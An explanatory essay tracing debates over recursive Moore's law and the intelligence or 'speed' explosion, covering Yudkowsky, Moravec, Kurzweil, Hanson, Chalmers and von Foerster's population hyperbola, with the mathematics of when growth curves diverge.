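In 2008 Yudkowsky addressed the claim that Moore's law was already recursive because engineers use computers. He guessed that if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, the doubling time would lengthen from 18 months to perhaps 19, and that if they had sealed machines from 2018, it would shorten to perhaps 17. But if the engineers were human minds running on the chips they design, giving them chips from six doublings in the future would make their research proceed 64 times faster by the calendar.

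A reader objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on 1998 hardware. Yudkowsky replied that Intel would connect many old machines together and that the expense would hardly affect its progress, though he did not work in the industry and invited anyone who did to correct him. If he was right, better design tools had contributed only a little to the pace of progress. That would answer the part of Kitchen's objection about tools, but the test has no bearing on the other part, about the growing number of designers.

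Making researchers think faster is also different from adding more of them. Yudkowsky wrote that ten thousand researchers cannot do in one year what a hundred can do in a hundred years, because some steps depend on the results of others. In Solomonoff's equations, a community's productivity rises in proportion to its size, which requires research to divide well among many workers. Yudkowsky's version avoids that assumption because each researcher thinks faster, but this makes it depend more on everything besides their thinking keeping pace.

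The 34 hours are hard to believe because the researchers would have to design, build and test ten generations of chips in that time, moving onto each in turn, with two minutes for the last. Yudkowsky's 2008 scenario deals with this by assuming that robots and sensors improve along the same curve as the chips. During the twentieth doubling everything runs about 500,000 times faster than at the start, so a factory robot whose arm once moved at one meter a second would have to move it at about 500 kilometers a second, more than forty times Earth's escape velocity. Much smaller machines could avoid some of this problem because their parts travel shorter distances, but the argument would then depend on a manufacturing technology that does not follow from Moore's law.

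Yudkowsky suggested that if hands and eyes are the bottleneck, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead of the chips' rate. If robots and sensors doubled in speed only every ten subjective years, and all the work went at their pace, the stepwise sum would come to 20 years. If they stopped improving, nothing would diverge. The derivation assumes that none of chip research is calendar-bound, though how much of it actually is remains a factual question.

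### Limits and the speed explosion

Yudkowsky accepted that infinite computation in a finite time would require physics very different from what we know. Even so, a high but finite limit on computing speed would barely change the schedule. Suppose that no computer can ever be more than a billion times as fast as the first human-equivalent ones. On the stepwise schedule, speed reaches that limit after 30 doublings, a tenth of a second before the four years are over, and stays there. If the limit is a thousandfold, speed reaches it 34 hours before the end. In both cases, speed increases eightfold in the first three and a half years, and the rest of the growth happens in the last six months.

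If the limit were low, so that computers could become only eight times as fast, growth would stop after three and a half years, before the curve became nearly vertical. Researchers would then do eight years of thinking in each calendar year, which would still be an enormous change in the pace of research.

Faster researchers would also get past temporary obstacles in less calendar time. Yudkowsky imagined an obstacle that would have halted human engineers for ten years from around 2020. Researchers running 64 times faster would still need ten subjective years to overcome it, but only eight calendar weeks would pass. A slowdown that steadily worsened as chips approached their limits would be a bigger problem. Yudkowsky allowed that Moore's law might slow in this way before it stopped completely, in which case the steepest part of the curve might never come.

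Forethought's recent paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* models a related process in which growth has a ceiling. AI systems do AI research and improve the software they run on, so new chips play no part in the feedback. The paper places the ceiling between a million and ten million billion times the starting efficiency. It estimates a chance of about 60% that at least three years' worth of progress, at recent rates, would fit into one year or less, and a chance of about 20% for ten years' worth. Several of the inputs are guesses, but in the model progress has a good chance of being abrupt despite the finite ceiling, though far less abrupt than ten doublings in 34 hours.

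The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave the hardware argument its current name, the "speed explosion", in *The Singularity*, and credited the argument to Solomonoff's paper and Yudkowsky's essay. The label fits Solomonoff's equations only loosely, because the quantity that becomes infinite in them is the size of the research community. Chalmers notes that Solomonoff also discusses a "population explosion" of artificial researchers.

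Chalmers separates the speed explosion from Good's intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever more intelligent machines. Either could happen without the other, since machines might become much faster while thinking no better than people, or become more intelligent at a steady pace. In his combined version, if every two subjective years of work produce a machine that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level within four calendar years.

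Speed would rise much faster than intelligence on the way, however. After 20 doublings, with two minutes to go, speed would have increased a millionfold and intelligence less than sevenfold. The sevenfold figure requires a scale on which one machine can be 10% more intelligent than another, and Chalmers acknowledges that someone might deny that intelligence is a single measurable quantity.

Chalmers agrees that the laws of physics would stop both processes before infinity. He thinks human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level fairly quickly. He does not use hardware trends to predict when this would start, because he considers software the bigger obstacle to human-level AI. By 2010 Yudkowsky had marked his essay "obsolete" and no longer endorsed its date or its argument from hardware. Chalmers's main argument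 for superintelligence does not need the speed explosion. He uses "singularity" to mean Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not the machines also become faster or anything goes to infinity.

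## How must computing power grow with knowledge for the curve to diverge?

Computing power diverges if every doubling of knowledge more than doubles the rate at which computers produce new knowledge, by some fixed margin, however small. If the rate exactly doubles, growth is only exponential. Hans Moravec worked this out between 1997 and 2003, partly in correspondence with Vinge and with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who wrote popular books about accelerating technology.

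Moravec came to use two quantities, W for the world's knowledge and V for computing power. This let him ask separately how much faster computers become when people know more and how much faster knowledge grows when computers are faster. Yudkowsky had combined these two questions in his series of halving intervals.

### Moravec's first equations

Moravec's formula of 1997, which he later abandoned, had no W in it. Under ordinary Moore's law, computing power is V = exp(t), where exp(t) means e^t and e is about 2.718. The abandoned formula multiplies time by computing power, so that a year counts for more when computers are faster:

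V = exp(Vt)

V appears on both sides of the formula. Starting from 1 at t = 0, V rises to 2.718 at t = 0.368, where its slope becomes infinite although V is still small. No value of V satisfies the formula at any later time. The formula breaks down because it multiplies the whole elapsed time by current computing power, as if computers had always been that fast. A better model adds up the progress made at each moment at the speed of that moment, which requires an equation for the rate of change.

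In February 1999, Moravec assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computing power by the same factor:

V = exp(W)

Every doubling of computing power then takes the same amount of new knowledge, which is the first premise of the recursive argument. Whether the curve diverges depends on who produces that knowledge.

If a constant number of people work unassisted at a steady pace, knowledge grows at a constant rate, dW/dt = 1. Then W = t and V = exp(t), which is ordinary Moore's law.

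If computers produce all the knowledge, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power, dW/dt = V. The solution is V = −1/t, where t is negative and rises to zero. V is 1 at t = −1, 2 at t = −0.5 and 10 at t = −0.1, and it becomes infinite at t = 0. Yudkowsky later derived the same hyperbola from subjective time. Moravec noted that around t = −1 people might mistake the curve for an exponential.

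He considered a third case the most realistic. People keep working at their steady pace while computers gradually overtake them, so dW/dt = 1 + V. The solution is V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1), which also becomes infinite at t = 0. Here V is the computers' contribution to research as a multiple of the human one. If people alone would double computing power every 18 months, the equation gives this schedule:

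| Computers' contribution (human = 1) | Current doubling time | Time left before divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 17.8 months | 10 years |
| 0.1 | 16.4 months | 5.2 years |
| 1 | 9 months | 18 months |
| 10 | 1.6 months | 2.5 months |

Ten years before the curve diverges, computers have shortened the doubling time by less than a week. When they contribute as much as people do, exactly one of the original doubling times remains before the divergence. The approach is smooth because the equation assumes that computers contribute in proportion to their speed from the beginning, even while they are far too limited to do research on their own.

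### How weak can the link be?

Moravec soon thought that V = exp(W) was "surely too optimistic". He had been imagining independent innovations, so their gains would multiply. For example, a better sorting method might halve the computation a task needs, a new chip organization might get twice the computation from the same number of logic gates, and a new type of circuit might fit twice as many gates into the same space. Together these would multiply computing power by eight. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete or dilutes its effect, and searching a growing store of knowledge may take more and more computation.

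He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and computing power, and was surprised by how weak he could make them and still have computing power diverge. Suppose that computers do all the research, starting from W = 0. If V = exp(W), computing power diverges after 1 unit of time. With the square root of W in the exponent instead, computing power diverges after 2 units, and with the fourth root, after 24.

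Growth becomes exponential only when V = W, so that computing power is proportional to knowledge. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, as money does at a fixed rate of interest.

If V = W², knowledge again becomes infinite in a finite time. Moravec considered a square because the power of each computer might rise in proportion to knowledge while the number of computers did too. If people keep contributing, then dW/dt = 1 + W², whose solution is W = tan(t), which becomes infinite at t = π/2, or about 1.57. Moravec had expected no functions in this region to diverge. The boundary between functions that diverge and those that don't had to lie somewhere between V = W and V = W², but he found the equations in between hard to solve.

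### Where the boundary lies

He found the solution in October 2003. If x stands for knowledge and computing power is proportional to some power of it, the exponents between 1 and 2 can take the form (n + 1)/n:

dx/dt = x^((n+1)/n)

Starting from x = 1, the solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1, so x diverges after 1 unit of time. An exponent of 1.1 means n = 10, and an exponent of 1.01 means n = 100. As the exponent approaches 1, x takes longer to diverge, but it still does so in finite time until the exponent is exactly 1. Moravec wrote that for any exponent even slightly above 1 "there is a singularity, just far away".

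Such a small excess is enough because it shortens each successive doubling of knowledge by a fixed percentage, and intervals that shrink this way have a finite sum, however small the percentage. With an exponent of 1.01, each doubling multiplies the speed of research by 2.014, so the next one takes 0.7% less time. With an exponent of 1, all the intervals are equal and their sum has no limit. An exponent below 1 makes growth slower than exponential. At 0.5, for example, knowledge eventually rises only as the square of time.

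Powers are not the only possibility. Moravec also tried a rate just slightly faster than proportional:

dx/dt = x(1 + log x)

Here log x is the natural logarithm, the power to which e must be raised to give x. The solution is x = exp(exp(t) − 1), a double exponential, which is finite at every date. Squaring the whole factor 1 + log x instead gives x = exp(t/(1 − t)), which becomes infinite at t = 1.

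One general test covers all these cases. If dx/dt = f(x), where f is continuous and stays positive, then x takes a time of about dx/f(x) to grow by a small amount dx. The total time x takes to reach infinity is therefore the integral of 1/f(x) from the starting value to infinity. If that integral is infinite, x never reaches infinity.

| Growth rate of x | Time from x = 1 to infinity | Type of growth |
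|---|---|---|
| x | unlimited | exponential |
| x(1 + log x) | unlimited | double exponential |
| x(1 + log x)² | 1 | divergence |
| x^1.01 | 100 | divergence |
| x² | 1 | divergence |

The test determines whether x diverges, not how fast it grows at any ordinary time. Moravec added another layer of logarithm to his equation and got x = exp(exp(exp(t) − 1) − 1), which never diverges. At t = 2, this x is about 10^258, while the curve with exponent 1.01 is only at 7.5, even though that curve eventually becomes infinite. For anyone living through such growth, how fast x is rising now could matter much more than whether the equation eventually diverges.

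Moravec noticed that he could keep adding layers forever, and imagined that the limit might be a function "infinitesimally away from triggering a singularity". But the infinite product he wrote down has no finite value for any x above 1, because its factors approach 1 too slowly, so it does not provide a last function that avoids a singularity.

### Kurzweil's double exponential

Kurzweil believed that computing grows double exponentially. In his 2001 model, as Sandberg describes it, computing power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power. This is Moravec's V = W, which gives an ordinary exponential. Kurzweil also assumed that society devotes exponentially growing resources to computing. Multiplying the rate of research by those resources makes the exponent grow exponentially.

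In this model, resources follow a fixed schedule, however much people learn. Sandberg asks why they would not depend on knowledge, since knowledge makes the economy richer and so able to buy more computers. If resources rose in proportion to knowledge, the rate of research would rise as the square of knowledge, and the model would diverge after 1 unit of time. Even if resources rose only as the hundredth root of knowledge, the exponent would be 1.01, which is still enough for divergence. Kurzweil's model stays finite because it leaves this feedback out. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, point out that some of the equations in Kurzweil's 2005 book also have diverging solutions, which he rejected in favor of the double exponential.

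In the correspondence, Kurzweil said he preferred it because he found it difficult to justify a rate of knowledge growth equal to the size of knowledge raised to a power greater than 1. As an analogy, he used the internet, whose value to him rises only logarithmically with the number of users. Since each of n users gets a value of about log n, the total value of the network is about n log n. Metcalfe's formula, a well-known alternative, puts the total at n².

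If knowledge grew at a rate of n log n, where n is the current amount of knowledge, it would follow a double exponential, but at a rate of n² it would become infinite in a finite time. Which formula describes a network depends on how much each user gains when others join, and Kurzweil estimated this from his own experience of the internet. His estimate is weak evidence about scientific knowledge. It would also have to be precise, because even a rate of n(log n)² would make knowledge diverge.

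Kurzweil thought infinite information was so unlikely that he tentatively ruled out any growth faster than a double exponential. Sandberg criticized economists for choosing growth equations this way. He compared models that contain infinities to theories of gravity, which remain useful although their equations contain them too.

### Chess and Murphy's Counterpoint

Kurzweil also objected that exponential gains in computing often yield only linear gains in knowledge. He gave the example of chess programs, whose ratings rose by roughly equal steps while their hardware improved exponentially. This objection challenges the equation dW/dt = V, in which doubling a computer's speed doubles the rate of discovery.

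In January 2018, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a graph showing that the pattern in chess had lasted. Computer chess ratings had followed a remarkably straight line for more than 30 years, although both hardware and algorithms had improved exponentially. The accompanying post suggested that designing better machines might be like chess. If the growth rate of intelligence is proportional to its logarithm, then over a time T intelligence grows roughly as T log T, barely faster than a straight line.

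This resembles Vinge's "Murphy's Counterpoint", under which software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Applied to research, the rule becomes dW/dt = log V. With Moravec's original link, V = exp(W), the logarithm of V is just W. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself:

dW/dt = W, so W = exp(t) and V = exp(exp(t))

Computing power grows double exponentially. It does not diverge, but it rises from 2.7 at t = 0 to about 500 million at t = 3, while ordinary Moore's law in the same units rises from 1 to 20. The Princeton calculation gives such a different answer from a similar logarithm because it does not assume that each step in knowledge multiplies computing power. The two assumptions combine as follows:

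| Effect of knowledge on computing power | Research proportional to computing power | Research proportional to its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps multiply it: V = exp(W) | divergence | double exponential |
| Equal steps add to it: V = W | exponential | slightly faster than linear |

Logarithmic returns in research therefore prevent divergence in both rows, but they prevent rapid acceleration only in the second. In the first row, the returns must be almost exactly logarithmic to prevent divergence. If research rose as the square of log V, dW/dt would equal W² and computing power would diverge. It would also diverge if research rose as any fixed power of V, even the hundredth root.

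Vinge saw the Counterpoint as a reason the recursion might never begin. Alexander Chislenko, another participant in the 1998 discussion, had a similar worry. If people can model the mind of a small insect, he wrote, a million times more memory and speed will just give them a lot of very fast insects. The equations assume that computers already do useful research, so they cannot be used to answer this objection.

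It is also hard to say whether chess shows logarithmic returns, because the answer depends on how playing strength is measured. Vinge admitted that his rule was "a bungle" as stated, because he had not defined the effectiveness of software as a quantity. Chess ratings are a defined quantity, but their scale is logarithmic. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should win about 64% of the time, or odds of about 1.8 to 1, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. If a program's rating rises steadily, its odds against a fixed opponent therefore grow exponentially. The relevant measure for the recursive argument would be how much useful research a machine does in a year, which neither ratings nor odds provide.

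Vinge suggested watching how people build large systems. If they kept using deterministic software engineering, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to non-deterministic, biological methods, the singularity was more likely, and he thought that in ten or fifteen years the most powerful systems might best be described in animal terms. The rise of neural networks, which acquire their abilities through training, fits the second case quite well. By Vinge's test, this counts against the Counterpoint, though it doesn't help determine the exponent.

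### Why past data cannot decide

Fitting curves to the history of computing may not settle the matter, because in Moravec's 2003 solution a diverging curve can stay close to an exponential for a long time. With n = 100, the diverging curve has reached about 37,600 at t = 10 and the exponential about 22,000, a difference of less than one doubling. If the doubling time at the start is 18 months, those ten units of time amount to almost 22 years of Moore's law, and divergence is still nearly two centuries away.

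Over the same period, the doubling time of the diverging curve falls from 18 months to 16.2. That change is much smaller than the disagreement over whether Moore's law meant doubling every 12, 18 or 24 months. Telling the diverging curve from an exponential is even harder because nobody knows the correct growth rate in advance. An exponential that grows about 5% faster matches the diverging curve at both ends of the period and stays within about 15% of it in between. Ordinary gaps between one year's best computer and the next are larger than that.

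Data covering a longer period help only in part. Nagy and colleagues analyzed six measures of information technology: storage density, bandwidth, calculations per second, and the cost of each. Five of the six series begin in the nineteenth century, and the one for computation runs from mechanical calculators through vacuum tubes and transistors to supercomputers. They kept only the points that set a record at the time, then fitted a family of curves that includes the plain exponential as a special case. The superexponential curves in this family are Moravec's (n/(n − t))^n with the scale and starting date left free.

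In all six cases, the data ruled out the plain exponential with statistical significance. Doubling times had shortened, and each fitted curve becomes infinite at some date. But the uncertainty in those dates was, in their words, "much too large to enable any meaningful timing".

Other curves without a date of divergence fitted about as well, including Kurzweil's double exponential and a curve made of two ordinary exponentials with a single change of pace between them. Nagy and colleagues compared the curves with a score that penalizes extra parameters. The two-piece exponential scored better than the diverging curve on five of the six measures, and the double exponential scored worse than the diverging curve on four, but the differences were too small to rank the curves with any confidence. The curves lie close together within the period of the data, but their extrapolations "diverge wildly".

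An abstract based on the same analysis, *singularity as phase transition* (2011), argued that influential writers on the singularity had biased the field by not taking seriously the possibility of growth reaching infinity in finite time. This criticism is fair insofar as those writers assumed that growth must be exponential, but the statistics do not favor divergence over the alternatives either.

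Even a clear hyperbola would not establish recursive Moore's law, because people did the research behind these records. More money, more engineers and better science could all have shortened the doubling times. Determining whether recursion would diverge requires knowing how much research each doubling takes, as well as when the doublings occurred. Economists later tried to measure the research required for chips.

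Trends can also stop for physical reasons that earlier data do not reveal. Processor clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004. According to *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, a post by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Kurzweil's 2005 book still projected the old trend to 2016, but actual speeds fell well short.

### The population curve that diverged in 2026

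World population is the best-known test of a diverging curve, because its date has now passed. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted an equation to 24 estimates of world population covering almost two thousand years. They argued that people who communicate can cooperate against nature, so a larger population might grow faster in percentage terms, not slower. The fitted equation, as *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) gives it, is

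N = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the calendar year. With the exponent rounded to 1, population grows in proportion to its own square, which is Moravec's equation with n = 1. It becomes infinite in late 2026, and von Foerster's paper gave the date as Friday, November 13.

The exact day, von Foerster's birthday, was a joke, as the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026) in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The calculation had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. Time's report on the paper when it appeared, *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, said that von Foerster did not really believe population would become infinite.

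The equation matched the actual population well for a few decades. For late 1993 it gives about 5.6 billion people, close to the real number. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy only around then. For mid-2023, however, it gives about 54 billion, while the actual population was 8.06 billion.

Even in hindsight, people disagree about when population growth fell behind the hyperbolic curve. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* dates the growing gap to the late 1970s. Yakovenko (2025), in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, refitted the curve with newer data and found that population followed a hyperbola from 1700 to 2000 that would have reached infinity in 2030. The percentage growth rate can fall behind a hyperbola long before the total does, because the total still includes all the earlier growth.

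Yakovenko recommends plotting 1/N, where N is population, instead of N. If population grows hyperbolically, 1/N falls along a straight line that reaches zero at the date of divergence, and any departure from the line is easy to see. The points have bent away from the line since 2000. The more common method, which plots the logarithm of population against the logarithm of the time remaining, requires the analyst to choose the date of divergence first. Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette had earlier tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on data up to 2000. Each date gave an acceptable fit with a slightly different exponent, so the data could not determine the date to within twenty years.

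The population curve also had a plausible mechanism behind it. In the model Yakovenko uses to explain it, a larger population adds to knowledge and technology faster, and better technology lets the population grow faster. Moravec's equations have the same two-way feedback, with computers in place of people. The feedback may well have operated for three centuries. It ended without a collapse or a food shortage because people chose to have fewer children, which, as Cohen said, von Foerster had not allowed for. The equation had no term for that choice, and nothing in the earlier data was a reason to add one.

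Chislenko had used population as a warning in 1998. He recalled that people first watched population, which for a time followed the hyperbolic "law". When population growth slowed, they plotted energy consumption, then expansion into space, and then computer memory and speed. He thought it natural to focus on "the parameters that are just about to peak", since those trends are the most exciting, and the history of the world then looks like preparation for the explosion of that one quantity.

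Heylighen (2007), in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, similarly suggested that hyperbolic growth had shifted from population to "human potential" when population growth slowed, as people invested more in fewer children. He acknowledged that this potential was difficult to quantify and extrapolated technological trends instead, which gave different years for the singularity.

Vinge agreed with Chislenko's observation but thought there was an objective reason to single out computer hardware, because powerful computation might plausibly lead to superhuman intelligence, which would drive further progress. Population and energy had no such connection to making better minds. This answer is reasonable, but it relies on a mechanism rather than the shape of a curve. The equations show that the mechanism can produce anything from nearly linear growth to infinity, depending on two relationships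 that nobody in the correspondence had measured.

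## Why did Robin Hanson reject the argument, and how was he answered?

Hanson rejected recursive Moore's law because nothing in the history of computing suggested that hardware's doubling time shrinks in proportion to the thought people put into improving it. Yudkowsky conceded that the scenario was implausible as a forecast but defended it as an illustration and as a cautious estimate of what faster minds could do. Hal Finney argued that computers were still too weak for the effect to show. Damien Sullivan thought the effect was already at work and had produced ordinary exponential growth.

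Hanson did expect machine intelligence to change the economy. Less than two weeks after his exchange with Yudkowsky, he announced a model in which machine intelligence makes the world economy grow about ten times faster.

### Smarter engineers and harder tasks

Hanson made his general objection in a comment on Vinge's ideas, written for the 1998 discussion. He thought some people imagined a single engineer working to make itself 1% smarter. They assumed that intelligence multiplies productivity, so a smarter engineer finishes the same task sooner, and that each further 1% is as hard to gain as the last. Hanson agreed that under these assumptions the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in a finite time.

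The result depends heavily on the second assumption. Suppose the first 1% takes a year. If every later 1% requires the same amount of work, each takes slightly less time than the one before, and the engineer becomes about 100 times as smart after a century and infinitely smart after 101 years. If each step requires 1% more work than the last, the extra ability only cancels the extra difficulty, so the engineer gains 1% a year forever and is about 2.7 times as smart after a century. If each step requires 2% more work, progress slows, and the engineer is about twice as smart after a century.

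Hanson expected tasks to get harder because people make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, but schools teach the most valuable concepts early, so further schooling eventually adds less. Factory workers improve more and more slowly with practice. Average IQ scores had risen steadily for a century, without accelerating, as the world found better ways to think and teach. Computers had made engineers much "smarter" for decades without speeding up Moore's law because, he argued, the engineers' design tasks had also become harder.

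Schooling and practice are weak evidence here because both take place in a human brain whose capacity hardly changes. Their gains would level off even if those of a mind that could redesign itself did not. The engineers are a better example because their tools kept improving.

Hanson also distinguished a higher level of output from a higher rate of growth. A faster processor makes some calculations cheaper, which raises world output once but need not make it grow faster afterward. For example, if calculations took up 10% of the world's resources and then became free, output could rise by about 11% and then keep growing at its old rate.

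In the recursive argument, research also speeds up, which answers the second objection. Researchers who think twice as fast deliver improvements twice as often, which raises the growth rate as long as improvements don't get harder to make. If they do, the higher rate doesn't last, so the second objection depends on the first.

### Finney's threshold

On September 7, Hanson checked Vinge's claim that faster simulation would bring faster progress against historical evidence. He measured progress by the growth of world output and saw two problems with the claim. Progress had sped up greatly over the hundred thousand years before about 1900, although human brains, the processors involved, ran no faster. Over the following century, computers had become much faster "without much increase in rates of progress".

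Finney, a programmer on the Extropians list, answered Hanson the same day. He wrote that many things affect progress, so computers could still make a difference even though progress had once accelerated without them. He also suggested that computers might have little effect until they passed a threshold. Primitive simulation tools would play no significant role, and total computer power might still be too small to contribute much. If that power kept growing with Moore's law and the economy, it would exceed humanity's total brainpower within a few decades. Computers with problem-solving methods as good as people's might then solve problems thousands or millions of times faster.

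This is a good answer to the historical evidence. In Moravec's equation for people and computers working together, computers hardly affect the doubling time until the last few years before divergence. The lack of visible acceleration in 1998 was therefore as compatible with recursion as with its absence. The threshold removed an objection to the argument but gave no reason to believe it.

Hanson replied that computers would make some difference, but not obviously enough for Vinge's scenario. Even if total computer power became what mattered, its existing growth rate would give a doubling time of perhaps two years, and he was not sure Vinge would count that as fast. His estimate assumes that computers would keep improving at the old pace after they came to dominate the economy, which Yudkowsky argued against.

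Finney also doubted that economic growth was the right measure. Laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could take them in, causing what he called "social shear" between people who pushed ahead and people who held back. Hanson thought this was already true of the ordinary economy. People had always had more ideas than they could put into practice, and the speed at which they could absorb changes had long limited growth.

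### Two readings of Moore's law

By mid-September, it seemed to Hanson that only Yudkowsky was willing to defend "explosive growth", by which he meant sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. Hanson asked him either to name the historical analogies he accepted or to state his theory concisely. Yudkowsky replied that he did not care about economic growth and expected a superintelligence with a billion times a human's raw power.

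Hanson found that unclear, since machines were already that much faster than people at arithmetic. He proposed measuring intelligence by the income a thinker can earn from solving real problems. He also asked Yudkowsky to define "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" more precisely. The closest thing to an analysis of speeds he could find in Yudkowsky's web pages was the passage in which each doubling takes half as long as the last.

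Hanson responded to that passage on September 18 in a post called "The Moore's Law Argument". He called it the closest thing he had seen to "a coherent argument for explosive economic growth". He took it to mean that hardware improves at a rate proportional to the computing power that goes into improving it, counting human brains as computers. But he could not tell whether Yudkowsky meant the computing power of all humanity and its machines, or only that of the people and machines doing hardware research.

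Hanson argued that if all of humanity counts, population growth should have sped up progress in computing. The world's population had tripled since 1930, which should have cut the doubling time to a third, but it had not. Over a much longer period, humanity had grown greatly while computer hardware did not improve at all. Hanson also asked why animal brains should be left out.

If only hardware research counts, the doubling time should have shrunk as the research staff grew. Hanson believed that it had not shrunk over the previous half century, but he was relying on a general impression and asked, "Anyone have figures on this?" Economists later produced such figures. He also doubted that having many more people work on computing in 1700 would have greatly shortened that period's very long doubling times, or that doubling the research staff the next year would halve the doubling time.

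Yudkowsky wrote that computers get faster because researchers and technicians find ways to make them faster, so counting all of humanity is a poor interpretation of his passage. His argument needs only the claim about hardware research. Hanson tested that claim against the number of researchers, but in Yudkowsky's scenario each researcher thinks faster, which avoids the problem of dividing research among more people.

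There are therefore two possible reasons why a growing staff had not shortened the doubling time. The extra people might have added less than their numbers suggest, which would be no reason to doubt that faster researchers would shorten it. Or each doubling might have required more work than the last, which would slow fast researchers too. This could prevent divergence only if the work at least doubled each time, and the research staff would then have had to grow at least as fast as computer speed.

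### An illustration or a lower bound?

Yudkowsky answered Hanson within three hours. He agreed that recursive Moore's law, taken as an actual scenario, "does not describe a plausible situation". He saw no justification for continuing the 18-month doubling forever, or for assuming that artificial intelligences would have exactly the same abilities as people and the same doubling time. He had written the passage to introduce the idea of positive feedback.

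He still considered it useful as a "least-case argument". The scenario left out molecular manufacturing, quantum computing and improvements in the quality of thought, each of which he expected to speed up progress. He argued that once machines could influence the speed of progress, past human progress would no longer be a guide to it, because the speed would depend on how far technology had already advanced.

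Hanson replied the same day that the scenario "may be greatly optimistic on other counts", and that Yudkowsky had to defend it against the criticisms before anyone could accept it as a lower bound on growth. He was right about the logic, because a scenario gives a lower bound only if everything it leaves out would speed growth up. Yudkowsky had listed omissions of that kind, but Hanson had pointed to one that would slow growth down, the increasing difficulty of the work. Yudkowsky's replies that day did not address it.

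Hanson also wanted Yudkowsky to specify how strong the positive feedback was. Yudkowsky had written that positive feedback "vastly speeds things up" and tends to push things to extremes. Positive feedback alone does not guarantee such rapid growth, since a savings account has it and grows only exponentially.

Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky's analysis persuaded anyone other than Yudkowsky himself. Yudkowsky told Hanson he was out of luck if he wanted "the kind of elaborate equations beloved of economic forecasts". Yudkowsky could have drawn a graph based on past trends in computing, earlier economic revolutions and the performance of EURISKO, a program that modified its own rules, but he thought the graph would be a "statistical lie".

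He did not apply his caution about equations to his own forecasts. In his first reply that day, he wrote that with a human brain's worth of computing power and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could create an intelligence with superhuman scientific abilities within five years. He expected the singularity to follow between one hour and one year later. He had given no calculation that would let anyone else check these estimates.

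Greg Burch, another member of the list, suggested that nobody could do the rigorous analysis Hanson wanted because nobody understood intelligence well enough. Hanson disagreed. He thought there were many reasonable ways to define intelligence precisely, and that much was known about how it helps technology improve. In his view, people who intuitively expected a singularity had not tried to express their intuitions in those terms.

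### Better minds on the same hardware

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) responded to Hanson, Max More and other commenters with an argument that relied more on better minds than on faster ones. He described an AI that rewrites its own program. Its computing power stays fixed in the short term, because more comes only after "months of Moore's Law", but its efficiency (how much intelligence the program gets out of that power) can change. A more intelligent AI can improve its own code, which makes it more efficient and therefore more intelligent again.

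Whether this continues depends on the size of each gain compared with the one before. If each gain is 90% as large as the last, the total is ten times the first gain, and at 99% it is a hundred times. At 100% the total has no limit. Yudkowsky called a process that dies out a "bottleneck" and the stage at which a process sustains itself the "Transcend Point". Hanson's argument implies that the gains shrink as the AI uses up the easy improvements.

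Yudkowsky did not estimate how large the gains would be. He expected the AI to get stuck while it could only make existing code more efficient, and then to improve sharply once it understood its own architecture well enough to design new abilities. He said it was "just a guess" that the efficiency stage would be the last bottleneck. He conceded that human intelligence might be a universal bottleneck, since people all have roughly similar intelligence, but he thought this unlikely because human brains do not redesign themselves. He wrote that an AI might stay at the human level through two or three more doublings of hardware, for ten years at most.

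This version of the argument does not depend on the history of chip research, so Hanson's evidence about hardware counts less against it. But there was far less evidence about self-improving programs than about hardware. EURISKO was the main precedent, and Yudkowsky acknowledged that it could not write the new abilities his scenario required.

### Was the loop already running?

Sullivan, who had criticized the argument in 1996, joined Hanson in responding to the passage from Yudkowsky's essay. He objected to its description of human engineers as "constant, unenhanced minds", because engineers use each chip to help design a faster one. He doubted that anyone could build current chips without earlier ones, at least within two years. He thought it might even be impossible, if keeping track of a modern processor's design exceeded a person's attention span.

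Hanson offered what he called a crude model of thought, in which a mind comes up with scenarios, evaluates them and remembers them. Paper had taken over much of the remembering, and computers were taking over the evaluation, which left people free to come up with scenarios. Next, computers would do that too. Hanson asked whether the result would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential", and answered, "I don't see why."

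Sullivan was right that past growth did not come from unaided minds, contrary to what Yudkowsky had assumed. But a loop that includes people may behave differently from one that does not. Suppose that each 18-month doubling consists of six months in which people come up with ideas and a year in which computers evaluate them. Infinitely fast computers would eliminate only the year, so growth would still be exponential, with a doubling every six months. If computers came up with the ideas too, that six-month minimum would disappear. Sullivan gave no reason to expect growth to remain exponential in that case.

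Yudkowsky returned to this question in 2008 in *Sustained Strong Recursion*, where he compared Intel's use of its own chips to a person who earns $100,000 a year, buys one bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. The bond raises the person's income slightly, but the income does not compound. He proposed testing the strength of feedback by imagining a sudden gain and asking how much it would speed up progress. He guessed that computers from 2018 would barely speed up Intel's engineers, so by this test Sullivan's loop was real but too weak to show what recursion could do.

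A reader named Jed, who had spent two years developing manufacturing processes at Intel, disputed the guess about the engineers. He thought that progress rose almost in proportion to computing power. For example, engineers simulate a chip's physics to find the paths that limit its speed, and better simulations let them leave smaller safety margins. He also doubted that Intel could simply link many old computers together, as Yudkowsky had suggested, because software that ran well on many processors was hard to write and even harder to change.

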